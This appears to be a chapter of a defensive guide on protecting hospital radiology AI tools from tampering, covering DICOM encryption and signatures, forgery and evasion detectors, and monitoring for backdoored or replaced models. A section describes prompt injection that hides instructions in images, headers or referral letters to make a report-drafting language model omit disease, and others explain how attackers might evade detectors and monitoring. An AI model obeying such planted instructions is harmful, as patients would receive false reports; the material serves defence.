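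A hospital that downloads a model should get it from the original publisher and first open it on an isolated computer, because some older file formats can run hidden code when loaded. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights. The American College of Radiology recommends extra oversight for models that the FDA doesn't regulate, including those that hospitals build themselves. If nobody can establish where a model came from, the hospital should limit what it lets the model do. For example, the model might suggest measurements for a radiologist to check, but it shouldn't decide which scans a radiologist can skip.

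## Checking that the images reaching the model are authentic

Even a sound model can give a wrong answer if someone changes the X-ray on its way from the scanner. A hospital can encrypt the connections between its machines, digitally sign the images, or do both.

An encrypted connection scrambles an image while it travels between two machines, so nobody on the network can read it. The receiving machine also rejects data that changed on the way. This protection ends when the image arrives. In the example hospital, each X-ray travels from the scanner to PACS and later from PACS to the AI platform. While it is stored in PACS, anyone with a stolen administrator's password could alter it, and the encrypted connection would then deliver the altered version to the AI platform. A digital signature stays with the image, so any system that verifies the signature later can detect an alteration. The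 signature doesn't hide the image or prevent changes to it.

### Secure connections

DICOM connections can use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the same encryption that protects web pages. Under the current secure connection profile in DICOM (2026), a product must support TLS 1.2, may support the newer 1.3, and must drop the connection if an integrity check fails. The receiving server must also support mutual authentication, in which both machines prove their identity with certificates (files that tie a public key to its owner). However, the hospital can switch mutual authentication off, and the machine that opens the connection doesn't have to support it. If it is off, an unauthorized computer could send PACS a fake X-ray over an encrypted connection.

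Without certificates, DICOM systems usually identify each other by a short name called an AE title. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues point out in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) that these names are sent in plain text and are easy to fake. DICOM also allows passwords, but servers may ignore them.

Encryption is also optional. DICOM's *Security* page describes it as a policy choice for the hospital and a design choice for the manufacturer. It says sites quite commonly exchange unencrypted DICOM through a virtual private network (VPN), which may not be advisable. The VPN protects images as they travel between two hospitals but not inside either of them.

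Recent scans of the internet found very little encryption. Yaben and colleagues searched for DICOM systems in January 2026. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by Huq and Alves, used data from a search engine for connected devices. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, by Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), also covered HL7 and FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health records.

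| Study | Date of scan | Systems counted | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | Exposed DICOM, HL7 and FHIR services | 94.4% had none |
| Huq and Alves | November–December 2025 | 3,627 DICOM servers | 5 (0.14%) used the port reserved for DICOM over TLS |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 vulnerable DICOM systems | None |

These figures probably overstate the problem for hospitals in general. The internet scans reached only publicly accessible systems, and operators who leave an archive exposed are unlikely to be careful about encryption. Yaben and colleagues counted only systems they considered vulnerable, so their count of zero may partly reflect that selection. Huq and Alves, whose employer sells security products, acknowledge that they would have missed TLS on other ports.

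The evidence on networks inside hospitals is older and less precise. In *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) wrote that very few scanners could encrypt or sign images and that hospitals did not commonly do either in routine work. Much of the literature they reviewed seemed to assume that a hospital's own network was safe.

Outsiders look for exposed imaging servers. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server for nine months and recorded 3,425 DICOM requests. About 87% were only checks that the server was there, but 12% were searches for records. On a real server without access controls, an outsider could also upload a false image.

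A hospital can encrypt its connections without replacing its scanners by installing a gateway, a device that accepts ordinary DICOM from a scanner and forwards it over TLS. Eichelberg and colleagues cite a working example from 1999. Data sent from the scanner to the gateway is still unencrypted, so the gateway should be in the same room as the scanner if possible.

### How a signed image travels

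Suppose one of the example hospital's X-ray machines supports DICOM's creator signature, which it adds when it creates the image.

1. The scanner computes a hash of the pixels and certain header fields, then signs the hash with its secret key. It puts the signature and its certificate in the image's header.
2. PACS recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that the certificate belongs to one of the hospital's scanners, because an attacker could sign a false image with a key of their own.
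3. The AI platform repeats both checks before it runs the pneumothorax tool. This catches changes that someone made in the archive or on the way from it.
4. If a check fails, the platform withholds the tool's result and the RIS moves the case to a radiologist's worklist with a warning. The PACS manager compares the image with the scanner's own copy, if it still has one, or asks the radiographer to confirm it.

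A failure mustn't remove the X-ray from the worklist. Otherwise, an attacker could delay a patient's diagnosis just by damaging the signature.

The signature protects only the fields it covers. DICOM (2024) requires a creator signature to cover at least a minimum set of fields, including the pixels, details of the equipment, and the identifiers of the study and image, but not the patient's name or number. Someone could therefore put another patient's name on a genuine X-ray and the signature would still verify. Manufacturers may sign more than the minimum, so a hospital should ask them to include the patient's details. The platform can also compare the signed study identifier with the one in the RIS.

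The base signature profile in DICOM (2026) also still allows MD5 and SHA-1, outdated hashing methods for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, draft, March 2026) proposes new profiles with modern methods and a newer certificate format. Until manufacturers adopt these or similar profiles, the hospital can require SHA-256 or stronger in its purchase contracts, since the existing profile already permits it.

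There are no good figures for how many hospitals sign their images. Yaben and colleagues chose not to retrieve images, so their scan could not count signatures. In *Medical Image Integrity Issues* (2024), David Clunie, the editor of the DICOM standard, calls integrity checks such as hashes and signatures "unusual, unnecessary, expensive" and says that people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient.

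Reliable storage may be enough to protect images from accidental damage, but it will preserve a deliberately altered image just as well as a genuine one. Benoit Desjardins, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, wants manufacturers to add creator signatures and have receiving systems warn when one is missing, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*. He found that manufacturers had largely left out the security features DICOM already offers. Eichelberg and colleagues say hospitals don't ask for signatures because few devices support them, and manufacturers don't add them because few hospitals ask.

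The example hospital gave low scores to attacks that alter a single patient's X-ray. The hospital would be sensible to encrypt and authenticate its connections now and require signatures when it next buys a scanner. Signatures would also help against criminals who demand money by claiming that stored scans are fake, because a hospital with a signed archive could check every image itself and find any that had been altered.

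### Legitimate changes that break a signature

The hospital takes about 137 chest X-rays a day. If 10% of them failed verification for harmless reasons, staff would receive about 14 warnings a day and would probably soon stop investigating them.

An image can fail its signature check for harmless reasons. Lossy compression changes the pixels, so the hash no longer matches. Zhang and colleagues note that even when the picture is unchanged, a system may divide the compressed data into different fragments, which can also invalidate the signature. De-identification causes failures too, as it does with the hashes of training images. Whether a header correction breaks a minimum signature depends on the field. Correcting a misspelt patient name leaves the signature intact, but correcting the hospital's name in the equipment details breaks it.

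DICOM (2026) gives archives two ways to handle digital signatures. Under the bit-preserving profile, an archive returns every value exactly as it received it, so the scanner's signature stays valid. Under the basic profile, the archive validates signatures where possible. Before it sends the image on, it removes any signature that permitted format changes may have broken and adds a new one covering the data it could verify. The bit-preserving profile is better for detecting tampering because the AI platform can check the scanner's own signature. With the basic profile, the platform has to rely on the archive's signature, and an intruder who controls the archive could sign an altered X-ray.

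If the AI tool runs in the cloud on de-identified images, the hospital needs to sign the images again. A gateway can verify the scanner's signature, remove the patient's details and sign the result with the hospital's key. The hospital should keep the original so that staff can compare it with the de-identified copy.

### Old scanners and missing signatures

An attacker who can't forge an image's signature can delete it. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that this works wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use. The hospital therefore needs a list of the scanners that sign their images, and the platform should treat any unsigned image from them as having failed the check.

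Suppose the example hospital has an old machine that takes a fifth of its X-rays and can't sign them. If the platform flagged every unsigned image, this machine alone would cause about 27 warnings a day. If the hospital exempted the machine, an attacker could delete the signature from another machine's X-ray and relabel the image as coming from the old machine. Comparing the image with the RIS record of where the examination took place would make this harder.

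Eichelberg and colleagues describe a better solution, in which a small computer receives images from the old scanner, signs them and forwards them to PACS. The signature shows only that an image hasn't changed since it reached that computer.

Someone also has to issue and renew all these keys. Eichelberg and colleagues found no well-accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically on a PACS network. If a certificate expires unnoticed, every X-ray from that scanner may fail the authenticity check until someone renews it. Signatures on stored images also become less reliable after a few years, as certificates expire and faster computers make forgery easier. This matters when an AI tool compares a new scan with one from eight years ago, but not when it checks an X-ray minutes after it was taken. A timestamp from a trusted outside service can show that the signature existed before the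 certificate expired, although the timestamp will eventually need renewing too.

### Discs and images from other hospitals

Many images arrive from outside, often on a disc the patient brings. The American College of Radiology said in comments to US health officials that physical media remain a common way to share diagnostic images, although most radiology staff would rather not use them.

The hospital has no record of its own to compare with an imported image. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) deals with a similar problem at an image repository, where someone might submit generated chest X-rays as real ones. Its intake procedure uses one model to check each image's technical quality and another to check for signs that it is synthetic. Even if an image passes both checks, the claim that it came from a real examination remains unverified until a provenance record supports it.

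A hospital can mark every incoming image as verified, failed or unknown. An X-ray from an unfamiliar disc starts as unknown, however convincing it looks. Staff can ask the other hospital to confirm the examination or resend the image over an authenticated connection. If the patient can't wait, the radiologist reads it, and the AI tool may run as long as its result can't lower the case's priority. The hospital can then sign the image with a key reserved for imports, which shows that nobody has changed it since it arrived.

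Imported files can also carry malware. A DICOM file begins with a 128-byte preamble that image viewers don't need and that may contain almost anything. In 2019, a researcher showed that an attacker could use this space to make a file that is both a valid image and a working program. Viewing the image doesn't start the program. A person or other malicious software has to run the file, but antivirus tools at healthcare facilities often skip medical images. *Part 10 Format security considerations* (Horn, 2020) contains the draft of a warning that the DICOM committee added to the standard in January 2020.

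The weakness affects discs and web transfers but not ordinary DICOM network connections, which don't transmit the preamble. Health Imaging's undated article *Imaging AI adds value to patient data* reports that no attack using the preamble had been publicly disclosed. It warns that AI brings in images from more outside sources, any of which could send such a file. A signature doesn't help because it covers only the data fields, which come after the preamble. Import software should erase any preamble it doesn't recognise, and the import computer should scan the files for malware and block programs on discs from running.

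### A compromised scanner

An attacker who controls the scanner can erase a pneumothorax from an X-ray and then sign the altered image, which will pass every later signature check. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The same limit applies to signed datasets and model files.

According to DICOM (2024), service or installation engineers typically set up the scanner's key and certificate. Someone with a stolen service account might therefore be able to copy the key. Storing the key in a security chip can prevent copying, but an intruder on the scanner could still use the chip to sign false images. The hospital can protect against this by limiting service access and accepting only signed scanner updates.

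DICOM also has an authorisation signature, which a named technician or physician uses to approve an image. The system identifies the signer through a login or smart card, and each site sets its own procedure for this (DICOM, 2026). The signature protects the image after approval, but the scanner may have altered the image before the signer saw it. Clinicians might still notice that an altered image doesn't match the patient's earlier scans.

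### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can recognise. A fragile watermark breaks when someone alters the image, much like a digital signature. A robust one survives compression and other routine changes, so it is better for identifying the image's source. Eichelberg and colleagues consider watermarks harder to remove than signatures, which would help in a hospital where only some scanners sign their images.

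The main objection to watermarks is that they change the image. Developers often put them only in the background, but software can't always tell which parts of an image are medically unimportant. A model trained on a mix of watermarked and unwatermarked images may also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. For example, if only the emergency department's scanner added watermarks, the model might associate them with serious illness.

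*VeriOrigin* (2026) addresses the first objection with a watermark that software can remove to recover the original image exactly. The watermark also shows where an image has been altered. It was less reliable on MR images, where it scored 0.715 out of 1 for locating the altered area, compared with 0.750 for a rival method. Even if the technology improves, the scanner and the AI platform must use the same watermarking system, and Eichelberg and colleagues note that no standard exists. Signatures are the better choice for a hospital with equipment from several manufacturers.

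### Software that detects forged images

Forgery detectors look for traces that image generators leave. They work without any support from the scanner, so a hospital could use one on an unsigned image from a disc.

These detectors have trouble with generators that were not in their training data (*HexMIL*, 2026). *HexMIL* presents a detector trained on CT scans altered by one generator and tested on scans altered by others. It did better than the existing detectors it was compared with, but attackers can keep switching to newer generators. *CTForensics* (2026) provides a broader test, with 75,990 images and ten generators. A hospital considering a detector should ask how it performs on generators it wasn't trained on.

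| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, authenticated connection | Changes on the network and unknown senders | Changes in storage | Support at both ends, or gateways |
| Signature | Any later change to the signed fields | False images from a compromised scanner | Keys, and systems that verify them |
| Watermark | Changes that disturb the pattern | False images from a compromised scanner | The same system at both ends |
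| Forgery detector | Generated or edited images, even unsigned ones | Some images from unfamiliar generators | Regular retraining |
| Evasion detector | Changes that mislead the AI model | Attacks designed to avoid it | Access to the model's scores |

### The October 2026 study on detecting evasion attacks

An evasion attack may leave the X-ray looking normal, so a forgery detector could easily miss it. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) look for such attacks by adding a little random noise to the image and observing how the model behaves.

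An evasion attack depends on a precise pattern of small changes, which random noise disrupts. The detector adds noise to an image and flags an attack if the model's score moves far towards the other answer. An image whose score barely moves is probably genuine. The researchers added noise to each image eight times and took the median result. They set the threshold at two standard deviations of the score changes seen in genuine images.

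They evaluated three models using 5,856 children's chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, 7,023 brain MRI scans and 3,200 photographs of the retina, reserving part of each collection for testing. They attacked each model with four established methods. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. The table shows the averages across the four attacks, with false alarms in brackets.

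| Model | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% (2.5%) | 97.9% (2.2%) | 93.0% (4.3%) |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% (3.7%) | 98.1% (1.8%) | 93.7% (4.4%) |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% (4.0%) | 94.1% (2.2%) | 89.0% (2.3%) |

These averages leave out images that the model had misclassified before the attack and attacks that failed to change its answer. In a separate analysis of ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, the researchers included both, and detection fell to 86.1%, or about 537 of 624 images. Among the 557 images that the model had originally classified correctly, the detector still caught 93.8%. Most of the drop came from the 67 that the model had already misclassified.

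In the example hospital, a false alarm rate of 3% would mean 1,500 false alarms a year, or about four a day. If someone attacked ten X-rays that year, the detector would catch nine or ten, and only about 1 in 160 alarms would be real. Investigating every alarm as a crime would be impractical. The platform could instead withhold the AI's answer and ask a radiologist to read the X-ray soon. Without that early reading, false alarms might move about 15 of the 500 patients with a pneumothorax from the front of the queue.

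### Whether a detector survives an attacker who knows about it

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attacker can't adapt to their method because attacks that survive noise are difficult to design, but they report no test to support so strong a claim. An attacker with full access to the model could add noise while preparing the attack and keep only the changes that still work. The researchers accept that their method would be weaker against visible patches, though they expect a person to notice those on an X-ray.

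The attacks in the study were also fairly easy to reverse. They stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which tends to leave the image close to the boundary between the two answers, where a little noise could restore the original one. A determined attacker would have good reason to keep altering the image until the wrong answer was harder to reverse.

All four attacks were conventional ones that adjust pixels directly. Pal and colleagues warn that tests limited to such attacks may underestimate a model's weaknesses. Their own attack regenerates the whole X-ray, and smoothing the image recovered very little of the model's lost performance. The detector adds noise rather than smoothing, so it might do better against this attack, but someone would have to test it.

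A manufacturer that offers an evasion detector should show results from testers who knew how it worked and tried to defeat it. Until then, the detector is a useful extra check against ready-made attacks. It shouldn't replace digital signatures, which detect changes made to the pixels after signing even if the attacker knows about them.

### Instructions hidden in images and text

The pneumothorax tool can't follow written commands, but a language model that drafts reports can. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction, such as the one in the CT image to call a diseased organ healthy, in material that the model reads. Akinci D'Antonoli explained to the European Congress of Radiology that instructions and data blur together in these models (Hall, 2026, *Cybersecurity Risks with Large Language Models*). A conventional program can keep its commands separate from the patient's data, but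 a language model receives both as one stream.

An instruction to the model can also be in text outside the image. Brendan Kelly told the congress that AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as write text, may also read PDFs, patient records and DICOM headers, according to MedicalExpo's *Do No Harm* (2026). An attacker might only need to send the hospital a referral letter. A signature doesn't protect against an instruction that was there before signing, and a minimum creator signature doesn't cover the patient's name, so someone could add an instruction there later.

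Akinci D'Antonoli cited a study in which simulated instructions embedded in medical images made a language model worse at detecting lesions. Hall's report gives no figure for the effect, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The size of the effect will also differ between models, but a hospital can measure it for its own tool in a sandbox. For example, if the tool mentions a pneumothorax in 90 of 100 test X-rays that show one, but in only 60 after staff add a hidden instruction to ignore it, the hospital shouldn't use the tool until the supplier has dealt with the problem.

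Separating data from commands reduces the risk. The platform can send the model only the header fields it needs and restrict what each may contain, for example by allowing only a number for age. It can look for text in the image and mask any that the scanner didn't add. It can also label a referral letter as material to summarise rather than obey, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it, so labelling is the weakest of these measures.

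Giving a system only the access its task requires, known as least privilege, limits the harm when separation fails. Kelly proposed that when an agent reads something from a less trusted source, "its permissions should drop to the level of the author of that information". Under this rule, an agent that has just read a letter from outside the hospital should lose its access to PACS and the appointment system. A report-writing tool needs permission to read one examination and save one draft, but not to send the report or change the worklist.

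Restricting permissions can't stop a report-drafting tool from leaving out a pneumothorax. The hospital can reduce this risk by comparing each draft with the result from a separate tool that detects pneumothorax and isn't affected by written instructions. If the two differ, the platform shows the radiologist both.

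## Monitoring a model in use for signs of tampering

The example hospital has tested its pneumothorax tool, verified the file and secured the connections that carry its X-rays. An attacker could still get in months later, so staff have to keep checking the tool while it is in use, which is called post-deployment monitoring.

In most monitoring, the hospital records how the tool behaves when it first enters use and investigates later departures from that baseline. A backdoor already in the model at that point is part of the baseline, so monitoring will reveal it only if the trigger becomes more common or someone studies the individual errors.

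### What to measure and how often

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists divides monitoring into people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool analyses all the right images and returns results promptly) and product (whether it finds disease accurately). The College says each department should name one person responsible for monitoring. It lets local teams decide how often to audit and what limits should trigger an alarm, in proportion to the clinical risk.

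A reasonable schedule for the example hospital would be:

| What to measure | How often | Tampering it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (the share of X-rays the tool marks as positive) | Weekly | Changed settings or a replaced model |
| Disagreement with radiologists' reports | After each report, with a review every quarter | A model that has started to miss pneumothoraces |
| Rejected or missing inputs | Daily | Blocked messages or damaged files |
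| Processing time | Daily | Added software or a different model |
| Flag rate and disagreement by scanner and site | Monthly | A backdoor or attack confined to one scanner |
| Outputs on the reference set | Nightly | A replaced model or changed settings |

Suppose the tool normally flags 4% of X-rays, or about 38 a week. If someone changes its settings so that it flags half as many, the count falls to about 19. Chance usually moves the weekly count by about six, so the drop would stand out within a week. It would be much harder to see in a single day, when the tool normally flags five or six.

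*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar schedule at the Mayo Clinic for 17 imaging algorithms that the clinic built and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails IT staff about technical failures as they happen. The team reviews usage, failures and changes in the incoming images every week, and each algorithm has a yearly review. Simple counts revealed that weekly runs of two algorithms had fallen to zero, in one case because someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. An attacker who blocked the images would cause the same drop. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems from radiologists who were waiting for results.

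The monitoring software should run separately from the AI platform, because an intruder who controls the platform could otherwise falsify the monitoring data too. The hospital also needs to keep the data long enough to investigate. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a monitoring service at two NHS trusts. The trial lost one trust's data on images and AI outputs because the system deleted them after 30 days. Abtahi and colleagues estimated that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, so a sensible minimum is to keep the data for a year.

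### Measures that don't need a confirmed diagnosis

A confirmed diagnosis may take weeks to arrive, and many patients never get one. In their *RadioGraphics* review, *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend two kinds of measurement that don't require a confirmed diagnosis. Temporal stability is how steady the incoming images and the tool's outputs remain over time. Predictive divergence is how far the outputs have moved from a baseline recorded at the start of clinical use. They also use the model's uncertainty to decide which cases people should check first.

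One way to calculate predictive divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of scores. With the usual scaling, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 90% of the tool's scores are low at the start, 8% intermediate and 2% high. If the shares shift to 80%, 12% and 8%, the divergence is about 0.02. The number means little by itself, so the hospital has to learn how much it normally varies from week to week before setting a limit.

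The review gives an example from a single scanner. After a software update in week 6, the divergence crossed its limit in week 7. Staff looked for the cause, paused the AI tool and rolled back part of the update in week 8. They fixed an error in how the system prepared images for the model, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10.

An attack on one patient a week would change about one score in 960 at the example hospital, too few to move the divergence noticeably. Comparing the tool with other models can help because it checks patients individually. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports that an earlier version of predictive divergence, from *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), did this with two similar models. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes a method that compares a product with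 five other models and needs no access to the product's internals. The method has been effective at identifying uncertain results when detecting brain bleeds. A backdoor in one product is unlikely to exist in five independently trained models, so a disagreement could expose it. If the attacker has erased the disease from the image, though, all six models may wrongly agree.

### How many cases it takes to see a change

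The Royal College of Radiologists gives an illustration in which the AI and radiologists disagree on 3% of pneumothorax cases in one audit and 8% in a later one. It suggests reviewing the affected cases and temporarily monitoring all pneumothorax results more closely. Whether the rise could be due to chance depends on the number of cases. For two audits of *n* cases each, with disagreement rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an average rate of *p*, a standard test statistic is:

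*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) ÷ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If nothing has changed, *z* falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about once in 20 comparisons.

| Change in disagreement | Cases in each audit | *z* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 8% | 125 | 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 3% to 8% | 500 | 3.5 | Clear change |
| 3% to 4% | 500 | 0.9 | Well within chance |

The example hospital accumulates 125 pneumothorax cases in three months and 500 in a year. Quarterly audits would therefore leave the rise to 8% uncertain, while yearly audits would show it clearly but late. The last row represents an attack on five of 500 patients, which raises the number of disagreements from 15 to 20, too small an increase for the statistic to reveal the attack.

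These figures assume a better tool than the example hospital's, which misses about 10% of pneumothoraces. A higher starting miss rate makes a change harder to detect. A rise from 10% to 15% with 500 cases in each audit gives a *z* of only 2.4.

Individual disagreements are worth reviewing even when the overall disagreement rate is inconclusive. At 8%, a quarter's audit would contain about ten disagreements, which a radiologist could review in 20 minutes. If five came from the same scanner on night shifts, that pattern would be more informative than the overall rate. The review could also expose the attack on five patients if those patients had something in common.

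Disagreement can also stay low during an attack. If someone erases a pneumothorax from an X-ray, the tool and the radiologist may both report a normal lung. Radiologists may accept the tool's answers more readily over time. At one of the trusts Luis and colleagues studied, the estimated chance that a reader accepted the AI's output rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was justified trust or automation bias, but either would lower the disagreement rate without any change in the model.

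### Control charts and running totals

A control chart plots a measurement over time between limits that it should rarely cross if nothing has changed. The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average, and a measurement falls outside them by chance about 0.3% of the time. A hospital that checked 30 measurements a week would have about four false alarms a year. With limits at two standard deviations, it would have more than one a week.

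An ordinary chart can miss a small, persistent change because each week's result may stay within the limits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total instead. For pneumothorax cases, the hospital could add 19 points for every disagreement and subtract one for every agreement, without letting the total fall below zero.

| Disagreement rate | Average change per 100 cases, before the zero floor | Average number of cases before an alarm at 60 points |
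|---|---|---|
| 3% | −40 | 1,140 |
| 4% | −20 | 440 |
| 8% | +60 | 82 |

When the rate is 3%, the total usually stays near zero, and a false alarm occurs about once every two years. If the rate rises to 8%, the alarm comes after about nine weeks, sooner than two quarterly audits could confirm the increase. The attack that raises the rate to 4% would take most of a year to cause an alarm and would have affected four or five patients by then. Staff would have to look at the cases to tell that alarm from a false one. Lowering the threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but also cause more false alarms.

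The baseline should stay fixed until the hospital approves a new one because, as with comparisons between updates, a moving baseline would hide gradual damage. According to Cook and colleagues, the Mayo Clinic bases its limits for weekly counts on data from before the current calendar year, which gives some protection against this.

Luis and colleagues tested CUSUM charts on the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray tools, using 898 old X-rays from one trust. The charts were adjusted for patients' age and sex, and were set to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report each finding. Most findings were stable, but four charts raised an alarm, including one for a mass in the centre of the chest. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers didn't adjust for the number of charts. Tracking twenty findings in both directions would produce about two false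 alarms on average, so some of the four alarms may be false.

The service also looked for unusual images and flagged 78 of the 898. About 90% of these had ordinary quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. By design, nearly a tenth of images would exceed the method's threshold even under normal conditions. The method could help staff choose images to inspect, but the number of flagged images isn't evidence of an attack.

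### What the reference set can rule out

The measures so far all vary by chance. A reference set largely avoids this because its images never change. Each night the hospital could send the same 200 X-rays through the tool and compare the results with those it recorded when it approved the model. The images should take the normal route through PACS and the AI platform, under clearly marked test identities so that nobody mistakes them for real patients' X-rays.

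Staff should compare the tool's scores as well as its final answers. A retrained or substituted model will usually give slightly different scores on most images, even if it makes the same diagnoses. If the hospital could see only the answers, testing 200 images would have a 98% chance of revealing a new model that differed on 2% of cases, but only an 18% chance if it differed on one case in 1,000. The final answers still matter because someone could raise the threshold for flagging an X-ray without changing any score. Some reference images should therefore have scores close to the threshold.

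If all 200 scores and answers are unchanged, staff can be fairly confident that nobody has replaced the model with an ordinary substitute. A substitute built to recognise the test images could still return the expected answers. The hospital can make this harder by keeping the images secret and replacing some every few months, after recording the approved model's results on the new ones.

The reference images come from storage, so they bypass the scanner and its connection to PACS. An unchanged result therefore doesn't show that today's X-rays are genuine. It also doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the 200 images.

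A changed result isn't proof of tampering either. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a legitimate update to software that measures lung nodules. When staff compared the two versions on the same scans, the versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in nodule size was large enough to alter follow-up. After an approved update, the hospital has to investigate the differences and record a new baseline. If the reference results change without an approved update, staff should switch the tool off while they find out why.

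### Telling drift from an attack

In the Royal College's other case, a routine software upgrade to a mammography system had an effect that looked much more like sabotage. The recall rate of an AI tool for breast screening tripled, and the tool marked nearly half of all examinations for recall. Nobody had changed the AI, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, to which the AI was very sensitive. Staff calculated a new threshold for the upgraded system, and the recall rate returned to an acceptable level.

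A reference set of older mammograms would have given the same results before and after that upgrade, so staff would have known to look at the incoming images. They would then check whether the change began on the day of the upgrade and affected only the upgraded machines. Timing alone isn't enough to show that the upgrade was the cause, because an attacker could wait for an upgrade and hope that staff blamed it. Staff should also confirm that the upgrade explains the size and type of the change, for example by processing the same raw image data with the old and new software.

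| What staff notice | Possible innocent cause | Possible tampering | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference results change | Approved update or new computer hardware | Replaced model or changed settings | Compare hashes and settings with the approved record |
| Flag rate jumps on one scanner, but reference results don't change | Scanner upgrade | Altered images from that scanner | Check the service record, signatures and the scanner's own copies |
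| Flag rate rises slowly on every scanner | More patients with the disease | Gradual changes to incoming images | See whether radiologists also report more disease |
| Number of analysed images falls to zero | Renamed scan type | Blocked messages | Check the routing rules and who last changed them |
| Missed cases share an unusual feature | A type of case the tool reads poorly | Backdoor | Rerun the images without that feature |

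AI tools often fail for reasons other than tampering. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025) lists equipment upgrades, new staff, changing patient populations and new diseases among the reasons that they fail after deployment. The cause may also be narrower than it first appears. At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck kept failing on a new type of CT scanner. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to the very large images and thin slices that the scanner often produced, rather than to the scanner itself.

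Staff can protect patients before they know whether drift or an attack caused a change. The American College of Radiology (ACR) advises practices to define stop rules, which state in advance when to withdraw a tool. If the example hospital switched its tool off, it would lose only its early warning for urgent cases. If the checks in the table find no innocent cause, staff should preserve the evidence and treat the change as suspected tampering.

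### Pooling results across hospitals

Hospitals pool their monitoring data in Assess-AI, a registry that the ACR runs. Each hospital submits its AI results, the text of its radiology reports, patient demographics and examination details such as the scanner and software version. Hospitals remove identifying details first, and the examination date is the only protected health information they need to send, according to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*. A language model reads each report and records whether the radiologist found the disease. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and compares the hospital with similar sites and the national average. It supports 12 uses of imaging AI, including pneumothorax detection, according to The ICE Community.

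Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, explain that a hospital can filter its results by scanner and software version. They recommend a monthly review of agreement, the frequency of findings and the stability of the inputs. Staff investigate disagreements locally with software that shows the images, the report and the AI's output together. Local investigation matters for detecting tampering because de-identified central records may lack the detail that connects the affected patients.

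Pooling data across hospitals can reveal an attack too small for any one hospital to detect. If a tampered model raises disagreement from 3% to 4% at one hospital, comparing two years of 500 cases each gives a *z* of 0.9. If the same increase occurs at ten such hospitals, the pooled data has 5,000 cases per year and *z* rises to 2.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Comparing hospitals also helps narrow down the cause. If every hospital using version 4.2 of a tool sees the same change in the same week, the manufacturer's update is the first thing to check. If only one hospital does, the problem is more likely to be in its own scanners, network or settings. If several unrelated products change together, the cause is probably a change in the patients, a new disease or a widely used scanner upgrade, rather than something the manufacturers did.

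An attack on five patients at a single hospital would still be too small to show up in the pooled figures. The language model also adds errors, which is why the ACR calls its output "surrogate ground truth". If it misread 2% of reports at random, the *z* of 3.5 for a rise from 3% to 8% would fall to 2.9. Because the registry relies on radiologists' reports, it can't detect an altered image that also deceived the radiologist.

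### Whether monitoring for drift can catch an attacker

A sceptic could object that this kind of monitoring was designed to detect drift. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes changes in performance to software updates, patients and equipment, and doesn't discuss attackers. Drift usually affects many patients and isn't deliberately hidden, but an attacker can target a few patients and keep every average within its limits.

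The objection is correct about targeted attacks, but the highest-scoring attacks in the example hospital's threat model are broad. Monitoring can greatly reduce the time before someone notices a broad attack, and so reduce the number of patients exposed.

| Attack in the threat model | Patients exposed without monitoring | Check most likely to reveal it | Patients exposed with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
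| Changed settings | 123 in 90 days | Nightly reference set, or weekly flag rate | 1 or 2, or about 10 |
| Replaced model | 123 in 90 days | Nightly reference set | 1 or 2 |
| Backdoor affecting one scanner | 100 in a year | Monthly results by scanner | About 8 |
| Pneumothorax erased from one X-ray | 1 | None of these | 1 |

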